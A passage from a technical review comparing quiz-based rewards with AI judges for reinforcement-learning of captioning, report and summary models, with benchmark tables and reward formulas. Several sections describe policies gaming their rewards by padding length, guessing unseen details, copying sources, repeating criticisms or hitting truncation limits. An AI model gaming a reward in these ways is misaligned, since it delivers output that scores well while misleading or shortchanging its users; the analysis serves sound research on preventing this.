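A 72B judge might have done better, but it would have had to score every caption at every training step. The quiz needed the 72B model only once per image, before training. This is a practical advantage, but Xing and colleagues make a broader claim in the CapRL paper, where they call judge rewards "fundamentally unreliable". Their later CapRL++ paper says only that such rewards "can be unreliable in practice".

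CapRL++ includes a test that is less like the reward. Xing and colleagues scored captions on a benchmark called HAT, using metrics that rely on GPT-based judging or on specialised matching:

| Captioning model | Coverage | Factuality | Average of four metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 59.3 | 79.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained with the quiz | 73.7 | 80.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 69.7 | 83.8 | 75.1 |

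So the improvement carries over to other ways of scoring captions, though coverage rose by 14.4 points and factuality by only 1.2, as expected from a reward that mostly checks whether a caption contains the answers. Xing and colleagues didn't test the judge-trained models this way, so the results don't show which reward works better.

### Captions as training data

Captions also serve as training data. Developers of vision-language models use millions of them to teach a language model what images contain, and this was the main purpose of CapRL. Xing and colleagues connected a language model with 3 billion weights to an image encoder and trained it on about a million captioned images. After ordinary instruction training, they tested the model on 12 benchmarks. This evaluation is quite different from the quiz because the model answered questions with direct access to the images.

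To isolate the effect of the captions, they kept the images of two existing datasets and replaced the text with captions from the quiz-trained model:

| Captions used in training | ShareGPT4V images | DenseFusion images |
|---|---|---|
| No caption training at this stage | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Original captions | 56.7 | 57.1 |
| Captions from the quiz-trained model | 58.7 | 59.9 |

The original captions raised the average by 1.2 and 1.6 points, compared with 3.2 and 4.4 for the new ones. The gains were largest on infographics and MM-Vet, a test of mixed skills. Results on GQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, hardly changed. With a different mix of images, the average was 59.7 with a million of the new captions and 62.0 with five million. Two larger language models also improved.

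These results are good evidence that the captions are useful, but only weak evidence that quiz rewards work better than judge scores. Xing and colleagues compared the new captions only with existing datasets. They didn't run the same experiment with captions from the judge-trained models, or even from Qwen2.5-VL-3B before reinforcement learning. That model is newer than both datasets, and its captions might already have beaten the originals.

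### Judging and quizzing the same surveys

The two kinds of score can also be compared without training a model, by scoring the same texts both ways. *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this with academic surveys, which are long articles that review a field of research. Four AI systems each wrote surveys on 20 computer-science topics. A judge compared each survey with a human-written one on the same topic and rated its outline and content from 1 to 5, with the human survey fixed at 5.

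For the quiz, a model wrote questions from technical paragraphs in human surveys. A reader answered them using passages retrieved from the machine-written survey, and a grading model marked each answer from 0 to 10, with the human survey fixed at 10. An answer scored zero if the passages didn't support it. The table also includes a version of the judge's content score without a human survey for comparison:

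| Survey | Outline | Content | Content, no human survey for comparison | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.57 | 4.42 | 4.97 | 1.97 |
| AutoSurvey | 3.88 | 4.03 | 5.00 | 1.58 |
| SurveyForge | 4.01 | 4.03 | 5.00 | 1.48 |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | 4.37 | 4.20 | 5.00 | 3.19 |
| Human | 5 | 5 | 4.94 | 10 |

The judge's content scores and the quiz put the same two systems on top, but in opposite order. This is weak agreement, since two unrelated rankings of four systems would share the same top two one time in six. Length may explain the difference in order, because LLM×MapReduce-V2 wrote by far the longest surveys and so had more chances to include the details the quiz tested.

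Sun and colleagues also used general questions, such as a request for a rigorous definition of the topic. These had no answer key, so a model decided which of two answers was better. OpenAI's system led in five of the seven categories, which is closer to the judge's ranking than the other quiz's results are. So the result depends on the kind of quiz as well as on the choice between a quiz and a judge.

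The two methods differ much more on how far the systems fall short of people. The judge scored their content 12% to 19% below the human surveys, and the quiz scored them 68% to 85% below. The quiz exaggerates the gap because its questions came from human surveys, which therefore contain the answers. One question asks how tiles and pixels in a rendering method relate to the architecture of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A good survey could easily leave this out. The reader may also have missed some answers because retrieval didn't find the right passage.

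But the judge's scores look too generous, especially without a human survey for comparison. Without one, the judge gave SurveyForge full marks on every criterion, although SurveyForge had the lowest quiz score of all, and ranked the human surveys last for content. When it rated one chapter at a time, the human surveys fell to 4.67, while the machine-written ones got between 4.81 and 4.98. ProxyReward's judge, which also had no reference, gave the 3B model's answers similarly uniform marks.

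### Agreement with human experts

Neither ranking in SurveyBench comes from human readers. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with experts' choices between two translations of a literary passage. In its method, TREQA, a language model writes questions about the original passage or a reference translation. A reader answers the questions from each candidate translation, and a small trained model scores how closely those answers match the ones from the original or reference.

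The first test had 180 comparisons, with source texts in six languages. With a reference translation available, the best version of TREQA agreed with the experts 65.0% of the time. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, agreed 62.2% of the time, or on five fewer comparisons. Without a reference, TREQA's best result was 57.8%, and the best result for a language model that judged the translations directly was 55.0%.

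On a second set of novels, also without references, the best judge was ahead in all three languages. Chance would give 50%:

| Translated into English from | TREQA, best version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge | GPT-4o as the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.0% | 62.0% | 44.0% |
| French | 47.3% | 54.0% | 33.3% |
| Russian | 58.7% | 61.3% | 52.0% |

The two judges used the same prompt, yet they differed by 9 to 21 points, more than the gap between the better judge and the quiz. This supports the suspicion that CapRL's small judges were a poor test of judging in general.

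The quiz could also pick up position bias, which people usually associate with judges. In some versions of TREQA, the question writer could see both translations, which helped it target their differences, but it often copied its answers from whichever came first. With those answers as the key, TREQA did very well when the better translation came first and worse than chance when it came last. Fernandes and colleagues reduced the problem by having the reader produce a new answer key from the source or reference text.

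### Comparing reports side by side

More recent evidence suggests a judge's accuracy depends heavily on how a trainer uses it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 judges and reward models on AI-written research reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. To make the choices hard, they matched the reports for length and kept only sets with fairly similar quality scores. In 160 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better report 92% of the time and Kimi-K2 88%. The best conventional reward model, a type that outputs a number without written reasoning, scored 68%. Prometheus, a judge with 7 billion weights, scored 50%, the same as guessing.

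The strong results came from showing the judge both reports at once. When each judge scored the reports one at a time, accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points. Qwen3-235B dropped from 81% to 52.5%. The judges kept giving the same few scores, most often 80 and 85, which produced ties and reversed rankings.

ProxyReward and CapRL both had their judges score outputs one at a time, which is a weaker use of a judge than comparing outputs side by side. ProxyReward could easily have used comparisons, because DPO requires only a choice between two answers. Comparisons are more awkward with CapRL's method, GRPO, which requires a score for every output. Comparing every pair in a group of eight captions takes 28 judgments. The order of presentation also matters, and in Liu and colleagues' tests on reports, changing it moved accuracy by up to 7 points.

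Other AI models determined which reports this benchmark counts as "better" by scoring them against detailed criteria. People with doctorates or in doctoral programmes then removed the cases they clearly disagreed with. Liu and colleagues examined 52 mistakes by hand and found that in 63.5% of them, a judge had used criteria other than the official ones. In one case, the official criteria gave the most weight to explaining why small models learn better from a larger model's outputs than from reinforcement learning, but three judges preferred the report that concentrated on reinforcement learning. Some of these "mistakes" are reasonable disagreements about what matters, and written criteria would settle many of them.

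### Training with a judge and a rubric

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained models with a reward that combines a judge and a rubric. The judge reads the rubric for the specific question and gives the answer one overall rating. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions five times, changing only the judge, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with written grading criteria:

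| Judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |

Every judge improved the model. The best was GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings had made all six of Guo and colleagues' models worse. The tasks and training methods also differ, so the rubric may not be the only reason for the different outcomes, but the result shows that judge rewards don't always fail.

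HealthBench favours this reward in the same way that PROXYQA favours ProxyReward's. Like the training, it grades answers against criteria. GPT-4o-mini did the grading, but Liu and colleagues got a similar ranking when they repeated it with a model from a different family.

The choice of judge also mattered in science, where accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost the best judge for medicine but produced the lowest score in science, so a trainer can't choose a judge just because it did well on another task.

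Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave 0.307 on HealthBench, between the results for each judge alone. Ignoring the answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed worked better. In GRPO, this means giving such an answer the average reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage is zero. Doing this for about 5% of answers raised the score to 0.347. The best combination paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini and also gave more weight to the more confident judge. It reached 0.364 in medicine, while its small lead in science was not statistically significant.

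These gains may be fragile. On a smaller set of health questions, ignoring 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring only 2% lowered it to 0.273. Such a small change in the filter seems unlikely to matter so much unless results vary a lot between training runs. The error ranges for the medical results account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so some of the differences between judges could be due to chance.

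Rubrics didn't stop answers from getting longer either. The untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters, compared with 3,869 after training with GPT-4o-mini and 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini reward reduced the average to 1,815 characters, and the score under the same limit rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

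### What a judge can see

Some reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench* are scored on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they follow the user's instructions. A quiz is well suited to testing comprehensiveness. It can partly test insight, for example with questions about why one method works better than another, as long as the question writer anticipated the explanation. A judge can recognise a good explanation that nobody anticipated, and can notice when a report repeats itself, contradicts itself, or answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

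Emphasis is especially hard to capture with a quiz. Suppose someone describes sudden chest pain and asks what could be causing it. One answer starts by telling them to call an ambulance, and another gives the same advice after a long list of possible causes. A reader would find the advice in both, so both would pass the quiz. A judge can prefer the first, and a rubric that requires urgent advice to come first can ensure that it does.

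A judge can see the whole text and still not check it properly. In some of the mistakes Liu, Zhong and colleagues examined, judges overlooked missing or fictional references because the report was full of precise numbers. In others, they mistook length and tidy formatting for depth. Sometimes a judge marked a true statement as invented because it lacked recent knowledge. A quiz handles the last case better if its answer key comes from a reliable source, because the reader doesn't have to know whether the statement is true.

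## False statements that no question tests

The terse library summary scored 4 out of 4 even though it contained the false statement that the children's room had flooded. A quiz-based reward does not penalize a false statement unless a question tests it. Even on the details that a quiz tests, the usual scoring rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose the policy is describing the kayak photograph and is 40% sure that the paddler's life jacket is orange. The quiz has a four-option question about the jacket's colour. If the caption leaves the colour out and the reader guesses, the question earns 1/4 on average. If the caption says "orange", the question earns 1 when that is right and 0 when it is wrong, so it earns p on average, where p is the chance that the statement is right. Stating the colour therefore pays whenever

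p > 1/4

Over thousands of images, captions that include guesses with a 40% chance of being right score higher on average than captions that leave those details out. Training therefore makes guessing more common, even if the policy never reasons about the reward.

Letting the reader decline to answer strengthens the incentive to guess. A question about a missing detail then scores 0, so any guess in the caption with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Hedging the guess doesn't improve the score, since a reader would probably answer "orange" whether the caption said the jacket is orange or might be orange.

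A trainer could penalise wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, stating a detail pays when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed | Expected reward at 40% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −1.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 |

The penalty works only if the reader declines to answer when the caption omits the relevant detail. If the reader instead picks at random among the four options, omitting the detail earns 1/4 − 3λ/4 on average, and the threshold returns to 25% for every value of λ. With λ = 3, for example, including a guess that has a 40% chance of being right earns −1.4 on average, while omitting it earns −2.

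A penalty also misses most invented details, because the question writer works from the photograph and writes questions about what it shows. One of them may well be about the life jacket, but nothing in the photograph would prompt a question about a dog that isn't there, so a caption can add the dog without losing reward.

### Did CapRL's captions become less accurate?

Tang and colleagues looked for this effect in CapRL's 3B model. They split its captions into short statements and had a vision model check each one against the image. The model's average correctness score over nine sets of images, where higher means fewer hallucinations, was 66.91, compared with 67.77 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model CapRL started from. The score fell on seven of the sets, by up to 3.2 points, and rose on the other two, including by 2.1 points on charts. Tang and colleagues call the overall increase in hallucination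 significant, but the average fell by only 0.86 points and they give no error range. They also plot a training run in which correctness falls in the later stages while the reward keeps rising.

In the HAT results that Xing and colleagues published in June 2026, factuality instead rose by 1.2 points, to 80.5, with the same starting model.

Both results can be correct, because the two groups used different images and different judging models, and perhaps different versions of the trained model. Such choices can change a score by much more than one point. When *VCap* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) applied the same factuality metric to a CapRL model on another set of images, the model scored only 63.8.

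In both results, the share of statements that are true, which is roughly what correctness and factuality measure, barely changed while the captions grew much longer. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, found that CapRL's captions were about three times as long as the starting model's. Suppose an original caption makes 20 statements and a CapRL caption makes 60. At the rates Tang and colleagues measured, the original has about 14 true statements and 6 false ones, while the CapRL caption has about 40 true and 20 false. The CapRL caption does so well on quizzes because it has more true statements.

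The appendix to *BalCapRL* includes two CapRL captions with examples of the extra errors. One is for a photograph of a pigeon on a stone statue, with a stone hand reaching towards the bird. The caption says the hand is gloved and probably belongs to a gardener. The other is for a photograph of a carved pumpkin, and it adds a scrap of paper with the number 4 on it, "possibly part of a shopping basket". The human description mentions no paper. A question writer given these photographs would be unlikely to ask about gardeners or shopping baskets.

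### Which facts get questions

Lu and colleagues argue that quizzes are biased as well as incomplete. A model asked to write questions about an image picks facts that stand out and are easy to ask about, and it tends to skip rare details, fine details and relations between objects. The policy learns to cover the kinds of fact that get questions, and it can become less accurate about everything else without losing reward. If this is right, adding questions from the same model will help less than expected, because most of them will test the same kinds of fact.

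Lu and colleagues argue this but don't count which facts real quizzes cover. Tang and colleagues offer some support. They plotted the images and questions on a two-dimensional map that places similar items close together. Questions from a single model left parts of the image area empty, while questions from four models covered nearly all of it. This evidence is weak because such maps distort distances.

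### Checking the caption's own statements

The most direct repair is to test what the caption says as well as what the image contains. Tang and colleagues added such a test to the quiz in CCCaption. They split each new caption into at most five short statements. A vision model looks at the image and gives each statement a score from 0 to 1 for how well the image supports it. The average of these scores is the correctness reward, and the total is

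R = αR_quiz + (1 − α)R_correct

Tang and colleagues set α to 0.05, which, as printed, gives the quiz only 5% of the weight. They say they chose a low weight because hallucinations are sparse, but that reason would make more sense if 0.05 were the weight on correctness.

On its own, a correctness reward favours saying little. Another statement raises the average only if it is more likely to be true than the statements already there. A caption whose statements are 90% likely to be true gains only from additions that are safer still, and a single obvious statement can earn full marks. Tang and colleagues tried each reward separately on Qwen3-VL-2B:

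| Reward | ChartQA: questions answered | ChartQA: correctness | OCRBench: questions answered | OCRBench: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Quiz only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

With the correctness reward alone, captions became more accurate, but the share of questions they answered in OCRBench, which tests text in images, fell by almost 10 points. The policy may have stopped transcribing words that were hard to read. Combining the correctness and quiz rewards gave the best results on both sets of questions and kept part of the gain in accuracy. However, the quiz reward alone did little harm to correctness, which rose by 1.3 points on one benchmark and fell by 0.4 on the other. Over nine sets of images, the final model's correctness was only 0.38 points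 higher than the untrained model's.

The drawback is that a vision model has to judge every caption during training, which CapRL had avoided. Tang and colleagues limited the extra compute by using a judge with 2 billion weights, but it is the same Qwen3-VL-2B that the policy started from. If the policy mistakes a shadow for a dog, the judge may well make the same mistake. The limit of five statements also means much of a long caption may go unchecked.

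### Using a second caption to find errors

VCap drops the quiz and compares the policy's caption with another caption of the same image. For the first round of training, this reference caption comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that the policy started from, so it can contain mistakes. A judging model receives the image and both captions, and its instructions describe three steps:

1. Find facts that the reference has and the new caption lacks, and facts on which the two captions disagree.
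2. Check each of these against the image. An omission counts only if the image supports the missing fact, and a disagreement counts only if the new caption is the one that is wrong.
3. Give scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality.

The reward is 0.05 times the correctness score, plus 0.04 times completeness, plus 0.01 times text quality.

Lu and colleagues use a simple probability model to argue that a mediocre reference is good enough. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference mentions m of them at random, and the new caption gets e facts wrong. The chance that none of the errors concerns a fact in the reference is

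P = ∏ⱼ (N − m − j)/(N − j), for j from 0 to e − 1

The symbol ∏ⱼ means multiplying the terms together. With 100 facts, 20 of them in the reference, and 5 errors, P is 0.32, so the judge has a 68% chance of finding at least one error. If the reference mentions 40 facts, the chance rises to 93%. The judge catches errors more often with a longer reference, but the policy does best by making no errors with any reference.

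The assumption that the reference mentions facts at random is weak, because models that write captions also favour what stands out, and the judge is instructed to pay more attention to salient content than to "background minutiae". VCap therefore shares some of the bias that Lu and colleagues criticise in quizzes. The probability model also covers only errors about facts that the reference mentions, which would exclude the invented dog. In practice the judge may still catch the dog, because it is instructed to check whether the caption includes objects that aren't present.

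After one round of training, factuality rose by 5 points. Lu and colleagues then repeated the training with parts of the reward or the judge's input removed:

| Training | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| Full reward | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| No correctness score | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| No completeness score | 81.0 | 72.9 |
| Judge without the reference caption | 76.3 | 70.2 |
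| Judge without the image | 81.4 | 73.8 |

Without the correctness score, captions covered more but were no more accurate than before training, much like CapRL's. Surprisingly, taking the image away from the judge (last row) made almost no difference to either measure, so most of the improvement evidently came from comparing the caption with the reference. This could work because the reference is a separate attempt by nearly the same model, and a detail invented in one attempt often won't appear in the other. On a second benchmark, removing the image had a larger effect, but still a smaller one than removing the reference.

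In a second round, Lu and colleagues retrained the original model using references written by the first trained model. Factuality rose to 86.4. Human reviewers then checked the problems that a judging model had flagged in captions of 500 images. They confirmed 494 false statements in VCap's captions, about one per image, compared with 442 in Seed 2.0 Pro's and 996 in GPT-5.4's. VCap also had the fewest confirmed omissions of the five models tested.

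These captions averaged 1,511 words, three to four times as long as those of the other models. Few people want to read that much about one photograph, although the length may suit training data. On one video benchmark, the error rate rose from 11.8% to 13.7%, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of claims that could be wrong. VCap also reintroduces a judge for every caption, and the judge's scores are only a rough guide to human opinion. The reward ranked pairs of captions the same way people did 61% of the time. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for chance, but they counted ties as agreement, so the true chance level is probably higher.

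### Separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and language

Ye and colleagues combine three rewards in BalCapRL. GPT-4o-mini splits the policy's caption and a reference caption written by GPT-5-mini into short claims, then computes the accuracy reward, which is the share of the policy's claims that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image. The coverage reward is the share of the reference's claims that the policy's caption includes. The language reward averages ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence, and drops to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice the reference's length.

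The pointing rule targets statements such as "the composition adds depth", which are uninformative but hard to call false. When Ye and colleagues removed the rule, the policy filled its captions with remarks about balance and tranquillity, and its score for accuracy and coverage fell below the untrained model's.

They compared the result with CapRL, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the starting model for both:

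| Model | Accuracy and coverage (DCScore) | Questions answered (CaptionQA) | Comparisons with other captions (CapArena) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

BalCapRL scored slightly higher than CapRL for accuracy and coverage, with captions less than half as long. CapRL kept a large lead in answering questions, as expected from its training. The CapArena result is less certain, because CapRL scored 24 points above its starting model instead of 17 below it when Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge.

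The length limits were necessary for accuracy rewards too. Without them, captions shrank to an average length of 81, apparently because the policy avoided mistakes by writing less. An upper limit alone didn't help, but a lower limit of half the reference's length stopped the shrinking.

BalCapRL depends on GPT-4o-mini to divide, check and rate every caption. Training the 3B model took about 37 hours on eight B200 GPUs. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4 as the judge made little difference at that size, so the judge may not need to be especially strong. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the pointing rule can also undervalue sensible inferences. For example, a caption that correctly identifies a family reunion may get no credit for it, because a reunion is not something one can point to.

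### Comparing captions claim by claim

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a more detailed comparison. The judge, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, lists the differences between the policy's caption and a reference that the same model wrote. For each difference, it uses the image to decide whether one caption is right, both are, or neither is. It then labels each error with a type and one of three levels of severity, which count as 1, 1.25 and 1.6 by default. In one version, the reward is

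R = 1 − E/(1.6D)

D is the number of differences, and E is the total weight of the policy's errors, which include both false statements and missing facts. If there are 10 differences and the policy makes two medium errors and one severe error, E is 4.1 and the reward is 0.74. A second version compares the policy's errors with the reference's, so the policy can gain from being right where the reference is wrong. Both versions penalise vague wording when the image is clear, because vagueness would otherwise be an easy way to avoid errors.

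The experiments also include two holistic judges, one with access to the reference caption and one without, which gave each caption one score from 0 to 10. Training with either judge quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and left out many more facts, especially when the judge had no reference. On a separate benchmark, training with that judge lowered the score for counting objects from 44.1 to 31.1, while the version of ClaimDiff-RL that compares errors raised it to 49.8. Part of the apparent gain in accuracy from a holistic judge can therefore come from saying less, which is the reverse of the problem with quizzes.

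With separate counts, a trainer can choose how cautious the policy should be. The table shows the average number of errors per caption on 160 images for three sets of severity weights:

| Severity weights | False statements | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Raising the weights of serious errors works much like raising λ. The policy makes fewer false statements, but it also leaves out more true ones.

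Of the four repairs, ClaimDiff-RL relies most heavily on its judge, the large commercial model Gemini. With eight captions for each of 10,000 images, one pass through the training set requires 80,000 detailed judgments. Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% correct. But Gemini also wrote the captions used in the policy's initial training and counted the errors in the final test, so mistakes that it consistently misses would not appear in the results.

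Even a judge as strong as Gemini found only 0.97 false statements per caption without the human reference caption, compared with 1.52 when it checked the same captions with the reference. Some of the extra errors may have been false alarms. Still, the difference suggests that a judge with only the image misses many errors, and the much smaller judge in CCCaption has only the image.

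## Ways to raise the score without writing better

A policy can also raise its quiz score with entirely true text by padding it, copying the source, or arranging the facts to suit the reader model. Padding has appeared in training with quiz rewards. The best evidence for the other two shortcuts comes from related rewards that share part of the quiz reward's formula.

### Including every fact

The basic formula counts correct answers and ignores everything else in the text. An extra sentence can add a correct answer, and it rarely removes one unless it is wrong or confusing. Since the policy has no access to the questions, it scores highest by mentioning everything it can. Captions then become lists of objects, colours and positions in no order of importance.

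*BalCapRL* showed that CapRL's captions grew to three times their original length. Another *BalCapRL* experiment limited captions to a chosen multiple of a reference caption's length. When the limit was equal to the reference's length, captions averaged a length of 121 and answered 74.0% of the questions on a separate test. When the limit was three times the reference's length, they averaged 313 and answered 75.9%, but their score in comparisons with other captions fell from −17.7 to −62.7. The reward in this experiment wasn't a quiz, but the result suggests that extra length can add few answers while making captions much less readable.

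A quiz score is a form of recall because it measures how much of the answer key the text conveys. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two responses and explain which is better. They tried rewarding each explanation for the share of a human reviewer's criticisms it included. The model learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its reward but worsened its benchmark results. A model matched the criticisms directly, without questions or a reader, but a quiz creates the same incentive.

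Recall had looked like the best measure before training. Its most accurate version agreed with the labels on 46 of 49 hand-labelled examples. The matching version of F1, which also penalises criticisms that the human didn't make, agreed on 42. Wang and colleagues used F1 for training anyway, partly because it was more stable. Late in long runs, the model also exploited F1 by repeating identical criticisms, so they instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

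### Three length rules

Suppose a quiz on some topic has 20 questions. A concise report supports 16 correct answers in 400 words, and a padded one supports the same 16 in 1,200. The table adds two other reports that the policy might write:

| Report | Words | Correct answers | No length rule | Zero above 1,000 words | Minus 0.0002 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 400 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
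| Padded | 1,200 | 16 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Filled to the limit | 1,000 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Notes | 150 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The concise report never gets the highest score. Without a length rule, it ties with the padded report, and both score lower than the 1,000-word report because one of that report's extra details happens to answer another question. The hard limit eliminates the 1,200-word report, but the policy can still pad reports up to 1,000 words. The limit would also give zero to a good report on a topic that needs 1,100 words.

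The penalty per word puts the concise report ahead of both long ones, but the notes now score highest. Each question is worth 0.05, the same as the penalty for 250 words. A 200-word digression therefore raises the score if it happens to answer one question, and an explanation that answers none lowers it, even if it is only 50 words long. With a penalty ten times as large, the concise report scores 0, the same as a blank page.

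Because GRPO magnifies small differences between rewards, even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect. Suppose four reports all have 16 correct answers and run to 400, 420, 440 and 460 words. Each additional 20 words lowers the reward by only 0.004, but the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The 60-word difference between the shortest and longest reports then affects the policy as strongly as a large difference in correct answers would.

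In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at LinkedIn (2026) tried several length rules on summaries of the site's members. They trained a small model to condense a member's profile and job-search activity into a short text. A larger model read the text and predicted whether the member would apply for a particular job. In the simplest version, the reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. This is much like a one-question quiz, except that the source doesn't contain the answer, which is something the member did later.

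Without a length rule, the summaries grew so quickly that Arora and colleagues stopped the run early. Asking in the prompt for two or three sentences slowed the growth but didn't end it. The team then subtracted 0.00001 × (L − 150)² from the reward of any summary with more than 150 tokens, where L is its length. The penalty is 0.025 at 200 tokens and 0.225 at 300. Summaries settled at around 150 tokens, and the penalty gave the policy no reason to make them shorter.

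A hard limit can fail in another way if a program cuts off long text and scores what remains. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the CORE summariser) describes training a model to rewrite search queries for TikTok. Rewrites stopped at 30 tokens, and one that reached the limit unfinished could score as well as a finished one. The share of unfinished rewrites rose while the reward kept improving.

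Wen and colleagues then added mild penalties for length and for hitting the limit, which together reduce the reward of a cut-off rewrite by about 3%. To test the penalties, they trained two models on the same week of data. With the penalties, the share of rewrites that hit the limit fell from 82% to 38%, and the average length fell from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens.

### Copying the source

When the policy's prompt includes a document, the policy can reliably score well on a quiz by copying from it. A copied sentence keeps the names, numbers and dates that the question writer used, so the reader can find them easily. Without a length limit, a copy of the whole document would score about as well as any summary could. Under a tight limit, a copying policy would produce disconnected, fact-heavy sentences.

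Copying is mainly a problem for summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. ProxyReward's policy has no document to copy, and CapRL's can copy only the words visible in an image. For quiz rewards, the problem is inferred from the formula, but researchers have observed it in training with a reward for faithfulness.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and some retrieved passages and trained them to write longer answers. A checking model estimated the probability that the passages supported each sentence. The reward was the share of sentences with a probability of at least 50%.

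They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in exact matches of five or more words, and as authored otherwise. They called a sentence vacuous if the checker accepted it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, the reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Here s_a is the share of authored sentences that the passages support, and s_c is the same share for copied sentences. Suppose s_a is 0.88 and s_c is 0.96. Raising the share of copied sentences from 30% to 80% then lifts the reward from 0.904 to 0.944, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. In this example, authored sentences are unsupported three times as often as copied ones. The actual ratio before training was between 2.3 and 4.4.

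The table shows what happened to a 9B Qwen model on one set of questions. All figures except length are percentages:

| Training | Answer length in words | Words copied | Reward | Exact match with known answers | Refusals | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 38.8 | 87.1 | 45.5 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 13.7 | 72.8 | 98.9 | 27.6 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 60.0 | 39.2 | 92.3 | 41.8 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
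| GRPO with a copying penalty | 36.9 | 11.8 | 92.0 | 20.2 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 55.7 | 53.4 | 94.6 | 41.8 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

Plain GRPO nearly maximised the reward with very short, mostly copied answers. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but the model refused more questions and wrote more vacuous sentences. The penalty's weight was 0.04, 40 times the weight in CORE, so strongly penalising divergence from the starting model didn't solve the problem. With the copying penalty, the model refused almost two-thirds of the questions.

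A quiz-trained policy under a copying penalty would be more likely to paraphrase closely, changing a few words to break up exact matches, than to refuse or give 14-word answers. A quiz would not reward refusals or answers that short, because they leave most questions unanswered.

The remedy in *Copying Is Not Grounding* gives credit to individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if it is authored, isn't vacuous, and has a support probability p above 50%. The credit is then

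φ(p) = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

This gives 0.26 at a probability of 60%, 0.85 at 90% and 1 at 100%. Ordinary GRPO, which scores whole answers, would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences in the researchers' samples and 75.5% of the authored, well-supported ones. These figures exclude answers with an advantage of zero. The new method compares each sentence with all other sentences written for the same question, and sentences without credit always rank last.

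Pham and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions. At the median, the error rate of authored sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%, as measured by models that took no part in training. Human annotators found 24.8% of one trained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. In 75 comparisons, people preferred the new answers 22 times and the original model's 12 times, with no preference in the rest. But the trained models refused less often when the passages contained no answer, and in those cases a judge preferred the original model's refusals.

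This method can't be applied directly to a quiz, because a quiz gives one score to the whole text. A trainer could ask the reader to identify the sentence behind each answer and withhold credit if that sentence is copied. This would discourage verbatim copying, but close paraphrases would still earn credit.

### Listing likely questions and answers

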